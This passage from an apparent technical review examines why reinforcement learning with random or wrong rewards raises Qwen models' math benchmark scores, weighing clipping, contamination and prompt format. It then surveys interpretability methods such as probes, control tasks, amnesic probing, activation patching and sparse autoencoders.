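The most common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), sets the size of the push by

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four of 16 responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the responses don't change the model. Training includes no worked solutions, so the model can learn only from responses it already produces.

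### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the answer key with progressively worse signals. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems on which it initially scored 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer in 64 earlier responses | 27.1 |
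| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced 74% of the gain from correct rewards. Even if most of the rewarded responses were correct, that would not explain the gain, because most of the penalised responses would be correct too, and the effects of the rewards and penalties should cancel out on average.

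The reward for wrong answers is less clearly free of correct content. Shao and colleagues note that many wrong answers are close to the right one, so the reward can still favour mostly sound reasoning. Some answers treated as wrong may also be correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in such rewards, cites an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which 16.4% of the labels built from a model's wrong answers were correct.

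Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, by contrast, gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Correct rewards clearly improved OLMo 2. Many papers had tested new training methods mainly on Qwen models, and Shao and colleagues warn that almost any reward can appear to work on those models.

The gains also depended on the age of the test. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from correct rewards and 10.2 from random rewards. The 2025 questions were written after the training data for every model in the study had been collected. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on these questions, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Each year's test has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

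### Python that nothing runs

Before any of this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its responses to MATH-500. It could not run the code, so it predicted the output itself. Its accuracy was 60.9% on these responses and 28.0% on the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%.

If the model had used code on every question with the same 60.9% accuracy, its score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards. This estimate is rough because the questions it first answered in words may have been harder or easier than the others.

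Shao and colleagues also got much of the gain without training. When they made every response begin by announcing a solution in Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose 15 points to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task gave a 19.4% improvement over Qwen's default prompt.

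These results suggest that 49.4% understates what the model could already do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised evaluations. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the official chat template, the fixed text placed around each question, greatly lowered the untrained model's score. They conclude that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score the model had without the template.

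Code explains only part of the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only in responses without Python, the gain from that reward disappeared. But when they applied the same restriction to the reward for wrong answers, the gain on MATH-500 was just as large as before, though the gains on harder tests shrank. The model may also have benefited from other habits, such as not repeating itself.

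Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose version, did worse with code than with words. It used code in 92.2% of its responses and was 39.9% accurate when it did, compared with 61.5% when it used words alone. Switching from code to words accounted for 93.9% of its average gain under the rewards that changed its method. Training therefore helped both models by making them use a method they already had.

### Can clipping turn noise into a signal?

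Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards could strengthen such a habit by a detail of GRPO called clipping. To keep updates small, GRPO ignores upward pushes on a token once its probability has risen past a limit, and downward pushes once it has fallen past another. With a margin of ε, the limits are (1 + ε) and (1 − ε) times the old probability. Under random rewards, the average push is then

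- upwards, if the probability is below the lower limit
- zero, if it is between the limits
- downwards, if it is above the upper limit

Wu and colleagues give an example with ε = 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping can push its probability up or down. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push it up. Random rewards would therefore tend to reinforce whatever the model already writes with high probability, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is often Python.

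To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. None of these runs reproduced the rise in accuracy and code over 650 steps. However, when they repeated the training without clipping from other random seeds, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell by chance. They left the mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper. In the February 2026 revision, they make clipping the main explanation and state that such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

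In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation. They derive an upper bound on the correction that clipping makes and conclude that this correction provides no meaningful learning signal. They argue that clipping makes a model's responses more uniform, but not necessarily more accurate. Both papers accept that clipping can narrow a model's behaviour, but they disagree on whether this is enough to explain the higher scores.

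Gupta and Joshi describe a theory of noisy rewards that also predicts no average progress from a coin toss. The strength of the learning signal is

*J* = 1 − share of wrong answers rewarded − share of correct answers rejected

A coin toss rewards half the wrong answers and rejects half the correct ones, so *J* is zero and the model should only drift. Flipping 40% of the rewards leaves a *J* of 0.2, which should slow learning without stopping it. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues that fits this. Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.9% on MATH-500 with no rewards flipped and 72.0% with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, but learned nothing when that share was 50%. The experiment did not use GRPO, so it does not refute the results of Shao and colleagues, but it is a reason to doubt that random rewards reliably help.

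### Completing the test from memory

Wu and colleagues propose contamination as the main explanation. They gave models the first 60% of each benchmark problem and checked whether the models reproduced the rest exactly. A model that has never seen a problem can sometimes guess a short ending, so they also tested Llama3.1-8B for comparison. The table gives the percentage of endings each model reproduced exactly.

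| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each problem's text, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, Qwen answered 2.0% correctly and Llama 1.0%. These results are strong evidence that the Qwen model had seen many MATH-500 problems in pretraining, probably with solutions. Random rewards also produced larger gains on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025, which is consistent with this explanation.

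The test cannot show how the model answers a problem when given its full text. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in benchmark problems, which would be hard if it had memorised only the final answers. But the model stopped using code when they rewrote the same problem with a different story. It may have memorised methods for familiar kinds of problem as well as particular solutions.

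### A test that nobody could have memorised

To remove contamination, Wu and colleagues used a program to generate new arithmetic problems. It combined whole numbers up to 100, and their fractions, squares and cubes, into calculations of up to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and tested it on 300 others, then repeated the experiment with ten-step problems.

The answers often had many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost always have been zero. For the correct reward, they therefore gave partial credit for a near miss. If *a* is the model's answer and *b* the right one,

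reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 100.5 instead of 100 earns about 0.75.

Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step problems. When Wu and colleagues rewarded wrong answers and penalised correct ones, performance collapsed. They conclude that the earlier gains came from contamination, not from the model's strength in mathematics.

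The experiment shows only that random rewards don't improve a strong model at every kind of mathematics. Besides being new, the problems differ from those in MATH-500 because they are long calculations with awkward decimals, and choosing a better method may not help much with those. Random rewards might still help on new problems written in the style of MATH-500.

### A circuit for retrieving answers

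If the answers were already in the model, why did it score only 49.4% before training? Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside a Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had been through this training. They first measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text a high probability:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

As the Qwen model was trained with wrong rewards, its perplexity on the MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. Yan and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the Qwen model was learning to go directly from a question to a stored answer, and that its general modelling of language was getting somewhat worse as a result.

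Yan and colleagues then copied internal signals from the trained model into the original one, one layer at a time, and counted how many correct answers this restored. Signals from the MLP layers restored more than those from the attention layers. The effect was strong from the early layers through layer 20, then dropped sharply at layer 21. Llama showed no such pattern. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of an answer and that later layers adapt to it. They also report that strengthening or weakening certain MLP units raised or lowered the gain from contamination.

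These tests are good evidence that training changed how Qwen reaches some of its answers, but weaker evidence that it had memorised those answers. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so a question that the model learned to solve by switching to Python would also count. They chose MinervaMath as one of their two main contaminated benchmarks because its scores changed so much, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B had completed only one of its 272 problems in the test by Wu and colleagues. Either that test misses some memorised material or much of the gain on MinervaMath has another cause.

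Accuracy also rose a little on LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues regard as free of contamination. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues attribute these improvements to a better answer format and to abilities the model already had, which could also explain part of the gain on the contaminated sets.

### How much depends on the starting model

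Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models with 7 to 32 billion weights, and argue that contamination of Qwen models cannot fully explain the gains. Some of these models were distilled, meaning they were trained on another model's output, which may be why they responded differently from the Llama models that Shao and colleagues tested.

One proposed explanation is that random rewards harm a model when they reinforce its wrong responses, so a strong model, which gives fewer wrong responses, is harmed less and is more likely to improve.

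Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this with two saved copies of one OLMo 2 model. One was from the end of the main phase of pretraining, and the other was from early in mid-training, a final phase of pretraining with selected texts and material aimed at particular tasks. Both copies trained on the same responses with the same random rewards, 16 times each, and then answered newly generated arithmetic problems.

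| Responses written by | Copy trained | Score before | Best score after | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main-phase copy | Main-phase copy | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Main-phase copy | Mid-training copy | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Mid-training copy | Main-phase copy | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Mid-training copy | Mid-training copy | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The mid-training copy gained more on average from either set of responses. Both copies had the same number of wrong responses that happened to earn a reward, so Chen and colleagues' explanation cannot account for this difference. Something in the starting weights must have affected how much each copy gained from the same training.

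The best scores overstate the typical gain. When the mid-training copy trained on the other copy's responses, its best run gained 66.5 points, but the average over 16 runs was only 4.5, so the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. Picking out the best run also requires scoring the runs against correct answers, which supplies the information that the random rewards left out.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the final number in a set format. A copy of the model from later in mid-training started at 20.5% on real problems, and the best of its 32 runs ended at 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction apparently prompted the model to answer in a way it had already learned, and some of the random updates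 made it do so more often.

In copies of the model saved early in pretraining, even correct rewards barely helped. In later copies, correct rewards worked but random rewards remained weak. From mid-training onwards, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. The test problems were synthetic, so the model cannot have memorised them individually, but the task-focused data in mid-training may have included similar ones.

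These results make it unlikely that contamination is the only cause. The strongest evidence for contamination comes from Qwen models on older public benchmarks, where memorised solutions, useful habits and a poor starting prompt can all contribute to the same gain. How much each contributes is still unknown.

The size of the effect of random rewards on current leading models is unknown. None of these papers reports testing random rewards on a model released in 2026. Mao and colleagues included OLMo-3-7B, and Yan and colleagues found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B date from 2025 and are far smaller than the leading commercial systems, whose weights outside researchers cannot train.

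### Misleading examples and corrupted reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning, which gives a model complete responses to imitate, could teach much more than a reward can, but some of its benefit remains even when the responses are wrong. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) studied instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many tasks described in words so that it can carry out new ones. They trained some models on task descriptions cut down to little more than the permitted outputs, and others on examples that paired inputs with incorrect outputs. Both groups performed about as well as models trained on the original descriptions and examples.

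Kung and Peng also tested a baseline that picked at random from the permitted answers to a classification task. It gave exactly the right answer 42.6% of the time. An instruction-tuned model with little training data scored 43%, and T5 without instruction tuning scored 30%. So guessing in the right format could match nearly all of the 13-point gain. This doesn't prove that the tuned model guessed, since it could have got different questions right. The comparison also used an older model and little data, so it is weak evidence about what larger models learn from millions of instructions.

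In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in longer responses. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 long reasoning traces, in which a stronger model works through a problem, checks its steps and sometimes starts again. Qwen's score on AIME 2024 rose by 40 points to 56.7%.

They then damaged the traces in different ways. Training on traces that ended in wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points compared with training on correct ones. Removing words typical of reasoning also had little effect. Deleting steps or putting them in the wrong order did much more harm. The traces helped mainly by showing how each step follows from the one before, which the model could apply to mathematics it had already learned.

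A trace with a wrong final answer can still contain many correct steps, so these data were not free of correct content. Contamination is also a concern, because two smaller Qwen2.5 models had completed some AIME 2024 problems from memory. But every version of the experiment began with the same model, so memorisation alone would not explain why disordered steps hurt performance more than wrong answers did.

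### New content, old content and format

A higher score after further training can mean that the model has learned to present its answers properly, that it now uses knowledge or methods it already had, or that it has learned something new. Each possibility requires a different comparison with the starting model.

A fair comparison that accounts for answer format uses the starting model with its best prompt and a checker that accepts any correct form of the answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the answer-extraction method alone can change scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. By this comparison, much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from random rewards was available without training.

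For old content, researchers let the starting model try each question several times. If it answers correctly with probability *p*, the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a 10% chance (*p*) of answering a question correctly on one attempt, it has an 81% chance of being correct at least once in 16 independent attempts. Training could therefore raise the single-attempt score on such questions from 10% to about 80% just by making the model more reliably produce answers it could already produce. This is useful to anyone who needs a correct answer the first time, but it is poor evidence of new knowledge.

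The best evidence here of new learning comes from correct rewards. On arithmetic problems newly generated by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards did better than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also improved, but did not pass that mark. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, correct rewards also affected Qwen's use of Python differently. Code became more common at first, then gradually less common as the model got better at solving problems in words. Shao and colleagues suggest that the model was learning real knowledge during that decline.

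Sixteen attempts can miss an ability that the starting model shows only rarely, so passing that mark does not prove that the model learned new content. Wu and colleagues describe the improvement as extending accurate single-step arithmetic to longer calculations. The model could already do each step, and it gained the ability to do many in a row without a mistake.

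## Testing what a transferred representation contains and uses

Scores on new arithmetic problems told Wu and colleagues that their model had improved. They could not show what its internal activations contained or which of those contents produced the answers. Researchers use probes to read the contents, and they change the activations to find out which contents the model uses. Probing takes five steps:

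1. Choose a property and label a set of inputs with it.
2. Freeze the model and run it on each input.
3. Record the activations at one layer.
4. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the property from those activations.
5. Test the probe on new inputs and compare its accuracy with baselines.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a translation model that takes English or French input. If a probe on the first hidden layer learns to tell the two languages apart, that layer carries information about the input language. A linear probe gives each possible label a score

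scores = *Wh* + *b*

and picks the label with the highest one. Here *h* is the list of activations, and the probe learns the numbers in *W* and *b*.

The simplest baseline always predicts the most common label. A stricter one is a probe on the same network with random weights, as in the protein experiments.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, high probe accuracy means that the property is present in the activations. Low accuracy means either that it is absent or that the probe is too simple to find it. A successful probe therefore reaches only the second rung of the ladder of evidence used for the audits. A more powerful probe would miss less, but it could also work out the property for itself. For example, a large enough network can find a tumour in raw pixels, but the medical knowledge is in the network, not the pixels.

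### Random labels as a control

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. A probe can do well without using grammar if it memorises each word's usual tag, such as "verb" for "walk".

For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help in predicting these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They then defined

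selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

The table gives their results for ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that process words in context. An MLP probe is a small neural network, here with one hidden layer. The untrained network has random weights but takes ELMo's pretrained word vectors as input.

| Representation | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
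|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe predicted real tags with 97.2% accuracy and the large MLP with 97.3%. But the MLP could also memorise nearly all the random tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence than the linear probe's about what ELMo's representation contains.

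ELMo's second layer may have learned something about parts of speech even though it beat the untrained network by only 0.3 points. The random tags were much harder to learn from it than from the untrained network, so its probe had less access to the identity of each word. Hewitt and Liang infer that this probe must have relied on something ELMo had learned from context. That is plausible, although selectivity doesn't reveal which features a probe used.

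Selectivity can also mislead. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in the control task, so the best model for that task just memorises each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested it was the best. One likely reason for the high score on random tags is that the representation itself stores each word's identity, which is all the control task requires.

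High accuracy with high selectivity is good evidence that a property is easy to read from a representation. Low selectivity is a reason to try a smaller probe, but it doesn't show that the property is missing. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses two controls, one that randomises the labels and one that randomises the direction the probe reads. It compares each result with the spread of the control's scores, because the two controls differed more in spread than in average.

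### How many bits the labels take

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard a probe has to work for its accuracy. Imagine a sender who knows the activations and the labels, and a receiver who knows only the activations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. The total cost in bits is

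*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels *t*ᵢ + 1 to *t*ᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

*K* is the number of possible labels, *t*ᵢ is the number of examples sent by the end of block *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on those examples gives to the next block's labels. The sum covers every block after the first.

Encoding a label takes 5.5 bits when the probe gives all 45 tags equal probability, one bit when it gives the right tag a probability of 0.5, and 0.014 bits at 0.99. A probe that learns from few examples therefore has a shorter code than one that makes many bad predictions before it has seen most of the data. Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with this measure, using a large MLP probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 contains ELMo's word vectors before the model adds any context.

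| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags needed a code nearly twice as long. Accuracy on this layer was misleading for eight of the ten probe designs, while the code was always shorter for the real tags.

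Voita and Titov also compared a trained ELMo with a version that had random weights above the word vectors. With random weights, part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. They say that the random network gained less than half as much from context as the trained one, which is true of their compression ratios but not of the bits saved. The word vectors alone needed 462 kilobits, so the random layers saved 168 kilobits, 62% of the 270 that the trained layers saved. For labelling phrases, the share was only 12%. Pretraining's contribution to a probe's success can thus differ greatly between the properties probed in the same model.

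A short code shows that the labels follow from the activations in a regular, easily learned way. The property may still be present when the code is long, but it is hard for this kind of probe to learn.

How easily a cue can be extracted also seems to affect whether a model will rely on it. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) describes experiments in which the amount of fine-tuning data a model needed to rely on the relevant feature depended on how extractable that feature was relative to the spurious one. *MultiContrievers* (2024) cites evidence that the extractability of gender in language models predicts gender bias in later tasks. But the link isn't dependable, since *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that training a model to rely less on a cue can make the cue easier to extract.

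### Information gained through transfer

The same kind of code can measure what a whole model gains from training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks*, transmit the labels of *k* new examples twice, once starting from the model as it was before training and once from the trained model:

information transfer = *L*(before training) − *L*(after training)

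The whole model keeps learning during the transmission, so it can score well either by being able to do the target task already or by learning it quickly. Training on randomly labelled images left the score close to zero even though the network could memorise those labels, which means that memorised examples don't count towards it.

Zhang and colleagues used this code to compare two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other on a colour-distorted copy of CIFAR-10. With about 100 labelled target images, the ImageNet network scored 58.9% and the other 71.9%. With about 10,000, the ImageNet network scored 91.8% and the other 84.6%. Which network scores higher depends on the number of labelled images, whereas the code adds up performance at every dataset size. By that measure, the ImageNet network had the larger advantage over a common reference model, at 2.44 thousand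 nats compared with 1.33 thousand (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

The measure counts any information about the labels, intended or not. If Bob fine-tuned Alice's digit network on pictures in which the two digits usually match, its ability to recognize the left digit would shorten his code for the right one, and the measure would count this as transferred information. A printed mark that predicted a disease in both the source and target X-rays would have the same effect. Better-scaled weights could also shorten the code.

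A large value therefore shows that training made the target labels easier to learn, and a value near zero shows that it did not. An experimenter could test whether the intended information was responsible by measuring the code length on target data where the suspected cue does not predict the labels, or by studying how the model extends a few examples to new inputs, as the inductive bias probe does.

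### Properties that a task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a model uses all the information a probe can find in it. They trained networks on MultiNLI, a benchmark on how two sentences relate, using only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was the same in every example, so it could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses.

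They then probed each network for tense, a task on which chance accuracy is 50%. For a BiLSTM that averages over the words of a sentence, the probe scored 82.9% when the network had been trained on mixed tenses and 82.8% when it had been trained on the past tense alone. Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and object. The probe could not have relied on memorising verbs, because its training and test sentences used different verbs.

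Much of this information came from the word vectors, which an earlier model had learned from other text. When the network started with random word vectors, the probe's scores fell to 63.8% and 63.1%. So a probe of a fine-tuned model can detect information that remains from pretraining, whether or not it is useful for the target task.

Unneeded information can also come from sources other than pretraining. In a synthetic task, a BiLSTM had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random places in half the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks. Alice's digit network likewise kept information about a digit that it never needed.

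These networks are older and smaller than today's transformers, but one counterexample is enough to show that a successful probe doesn't prove the model uses the information it detects. A failed probe is stronger evidence about use, since a model cannot rely on information that its activations lack. But a linear probe can miss information that is present, such as a property that the next layer computes by combining two features non-linearly.

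### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's activations. They train a linear probe to predict the property, then project the activations so that this probe can no longer predict it. For example, if the activations are (3, 4) and the probe uses only the first number, the projection gives (0, 4). They train a new linear probe on the projected activations and repeat the process until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label. Finally, they pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure how much worse it performs.

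Deleting any directions from a representation might hurt performance, so researchers also delete the same number of random directions for comparison. In another control, they give the model the correct value of the deleted property and retrain its output layer. If performance recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop.

They tried this on the last layer of BERT-base, which predicts words with about 94% accuracy when the input includes them. Dependency labels give a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject.

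| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, random removal | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
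| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |

Among the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, the clearest contrast was between the 12 parts of speech and the starts of phrases. Probes could detect both, but removing part of speech lowered performance by 27.7 points more than removing random directions did, while removing phrase starts did not lower it. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in performance, although six cases are too few to rule out a correlation.

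"Amnesic Probing" concludes that dependency labels are important for predicting words, but its control gives little support for this. Removing dependency information from BERT's representations lowered accuracy by 87 points. Removing 738 random directions, out of the 768 dimensions BERT uses for each word, already reduced accuracy to 12.3%, so only about five of the 87 points were specific to dependency labels. When BERT had to predict hidden words, both kinds of removal left accuracy at 4.67%.

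The negative result for phrase starts also has limits. With the word hidden, removing phrase starts at the last layer lowered accuracy slightly more than random removal did, and removing them from some middle layers had a larger effect. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not at the end. Deletion can also be incomplete. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from any of the first seven layers (with the words visible), the accuracy of probes for it on later layers was only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. The projection removes what a linear probe can read, but later layers can rebuild the property from what remains.

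The method can also delete too much. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that even in the most favourable case it could build for learning a single concept, the probe gave weight to other features, so removing what the probe uses would damage those features too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original procedure with two more precise ones. In two of three cases, removing random directions did more harm than the original procedure, which leaves no evidence that the model used the property. This did not happen with either of the more precise procedures.

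If removing a property lowers task performance clearly more than random removal does, the model probably uses that property or something closely correlated with it. If performance doesn't drop, the model doesn't need the property in linear form at that layer for that task. A study of transfer should remove both the core feature and the suspected cue, because a benchmark score can depend on either. It should also run the same tests on a network trained from scratch on the target data. If that network relies on the core feature just as much, pretraining may not have supplied it.

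### Replacing activations

Deletion leaves the model with activations that carry less information than usual. Activation patching instead replaces one component's activations with those from a controlled source and measures the effect on the output (*Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, 2025). Yan and colleagues used it to study memorised answers. For a pneumonia classifier, an experimenter could run the model on the same scan with and without a hospital's metal token. Copying one layer's activations from the run with the token into the run without it would show whether that layer carries the token's influence on the diagnosis.

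If the diagnosis changes, the copied activations can affect the answer. If it doesn't, the token may have no influence, or another part of the network may carry the same information. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a standard from earlier work that researchers should change one factor, leave the rest as intact as possible, and check whether the result moves in the predicted direction. In the example, the token should make a pneumonia diagnosis more likely only if it comes from a hospital where pneumonia was common in the training data.

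Probes and interventions sometimes give different results. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared them in models that handle text and images. In one pathway of BAGEL, a probe could read spatial information, but changing the direction the probe used did not selectively affect spatial performance, and neither did removing a 16-dimensional subspace. The paper takes this to mean that the information is entangled with the model's general abilities. In Chameleon-7B, probes did equally well at every layer, even though the layers differed in their effect on the output.

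An intervention can also produce activations that the model would never produce itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared natural activations with those altered by three common interventions. The altered activations differed more from natural ones than natural ones did from each other, even with methods that steer behaviour accurately. The output might then change because the model responds oddly to unfamiliar activations, so experimenters should report how far the intervention moved the activations.

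### Sparse-autoencoder features and their failures

Probes look only for properties that somebody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for features without labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

The *d*s are the directions, and *b* is a constant. Most of the *f*s are zero for any one input. Researchers look at which inputs make an *f* large, name the feature, and then change or delete it to see what happens to the output.

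*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used such features to analyze a probe that detected whether a language model was answering factual questions truthfully or deceptively. The paper ranked the features by how much the probe relied on them, and again by how strongly a small change in each would shift the model's preference between "true" and "false". Many of the features the probe relied on had little influence on the model's answer. A smaller set affected both the probe and the model, which makes them better candidates for what the model uses.

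It is less certain that the features are real units of the model's computation. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built synthetic activations from known features. Three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without recovering most of the features that produced them.

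On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had restricted to random values.

| Test | Trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The causal editing result matters most here because it shows that changing the output by editing a feature does not prove the SAE learned a meaningful feature. An edit using a partly random dictionary would also work. Feature names are also of limited use. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) could not use names to compare features between SAEs trained from different random seeds, because more than nine in ten sampled features fit no named category.

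If changing an SAE feature alters the output in the predicted way, and does so better than a random baseline, that is evidence that the model uses something along the feature's direction. If no feature matches the intended information, the SAE may have failed to capture it.

More ambitious tests check whether a network carries out a whole algorithm. In causal abstraction, researchers map each variable of the algorithm to part of the network's activations, then check that changing those activations has the same effect as changing the variable. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. A positive result is therefore informative only if the map is simple. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) gives the same reason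 for restricting probes to simple functions. Most studies use linear maps because they assume that networks store features as directions. A linear test can miss the intended information if the network stores it another way, but Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide how much more complexity to allow.

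## Testing how a model adapts and responds to changed inputs

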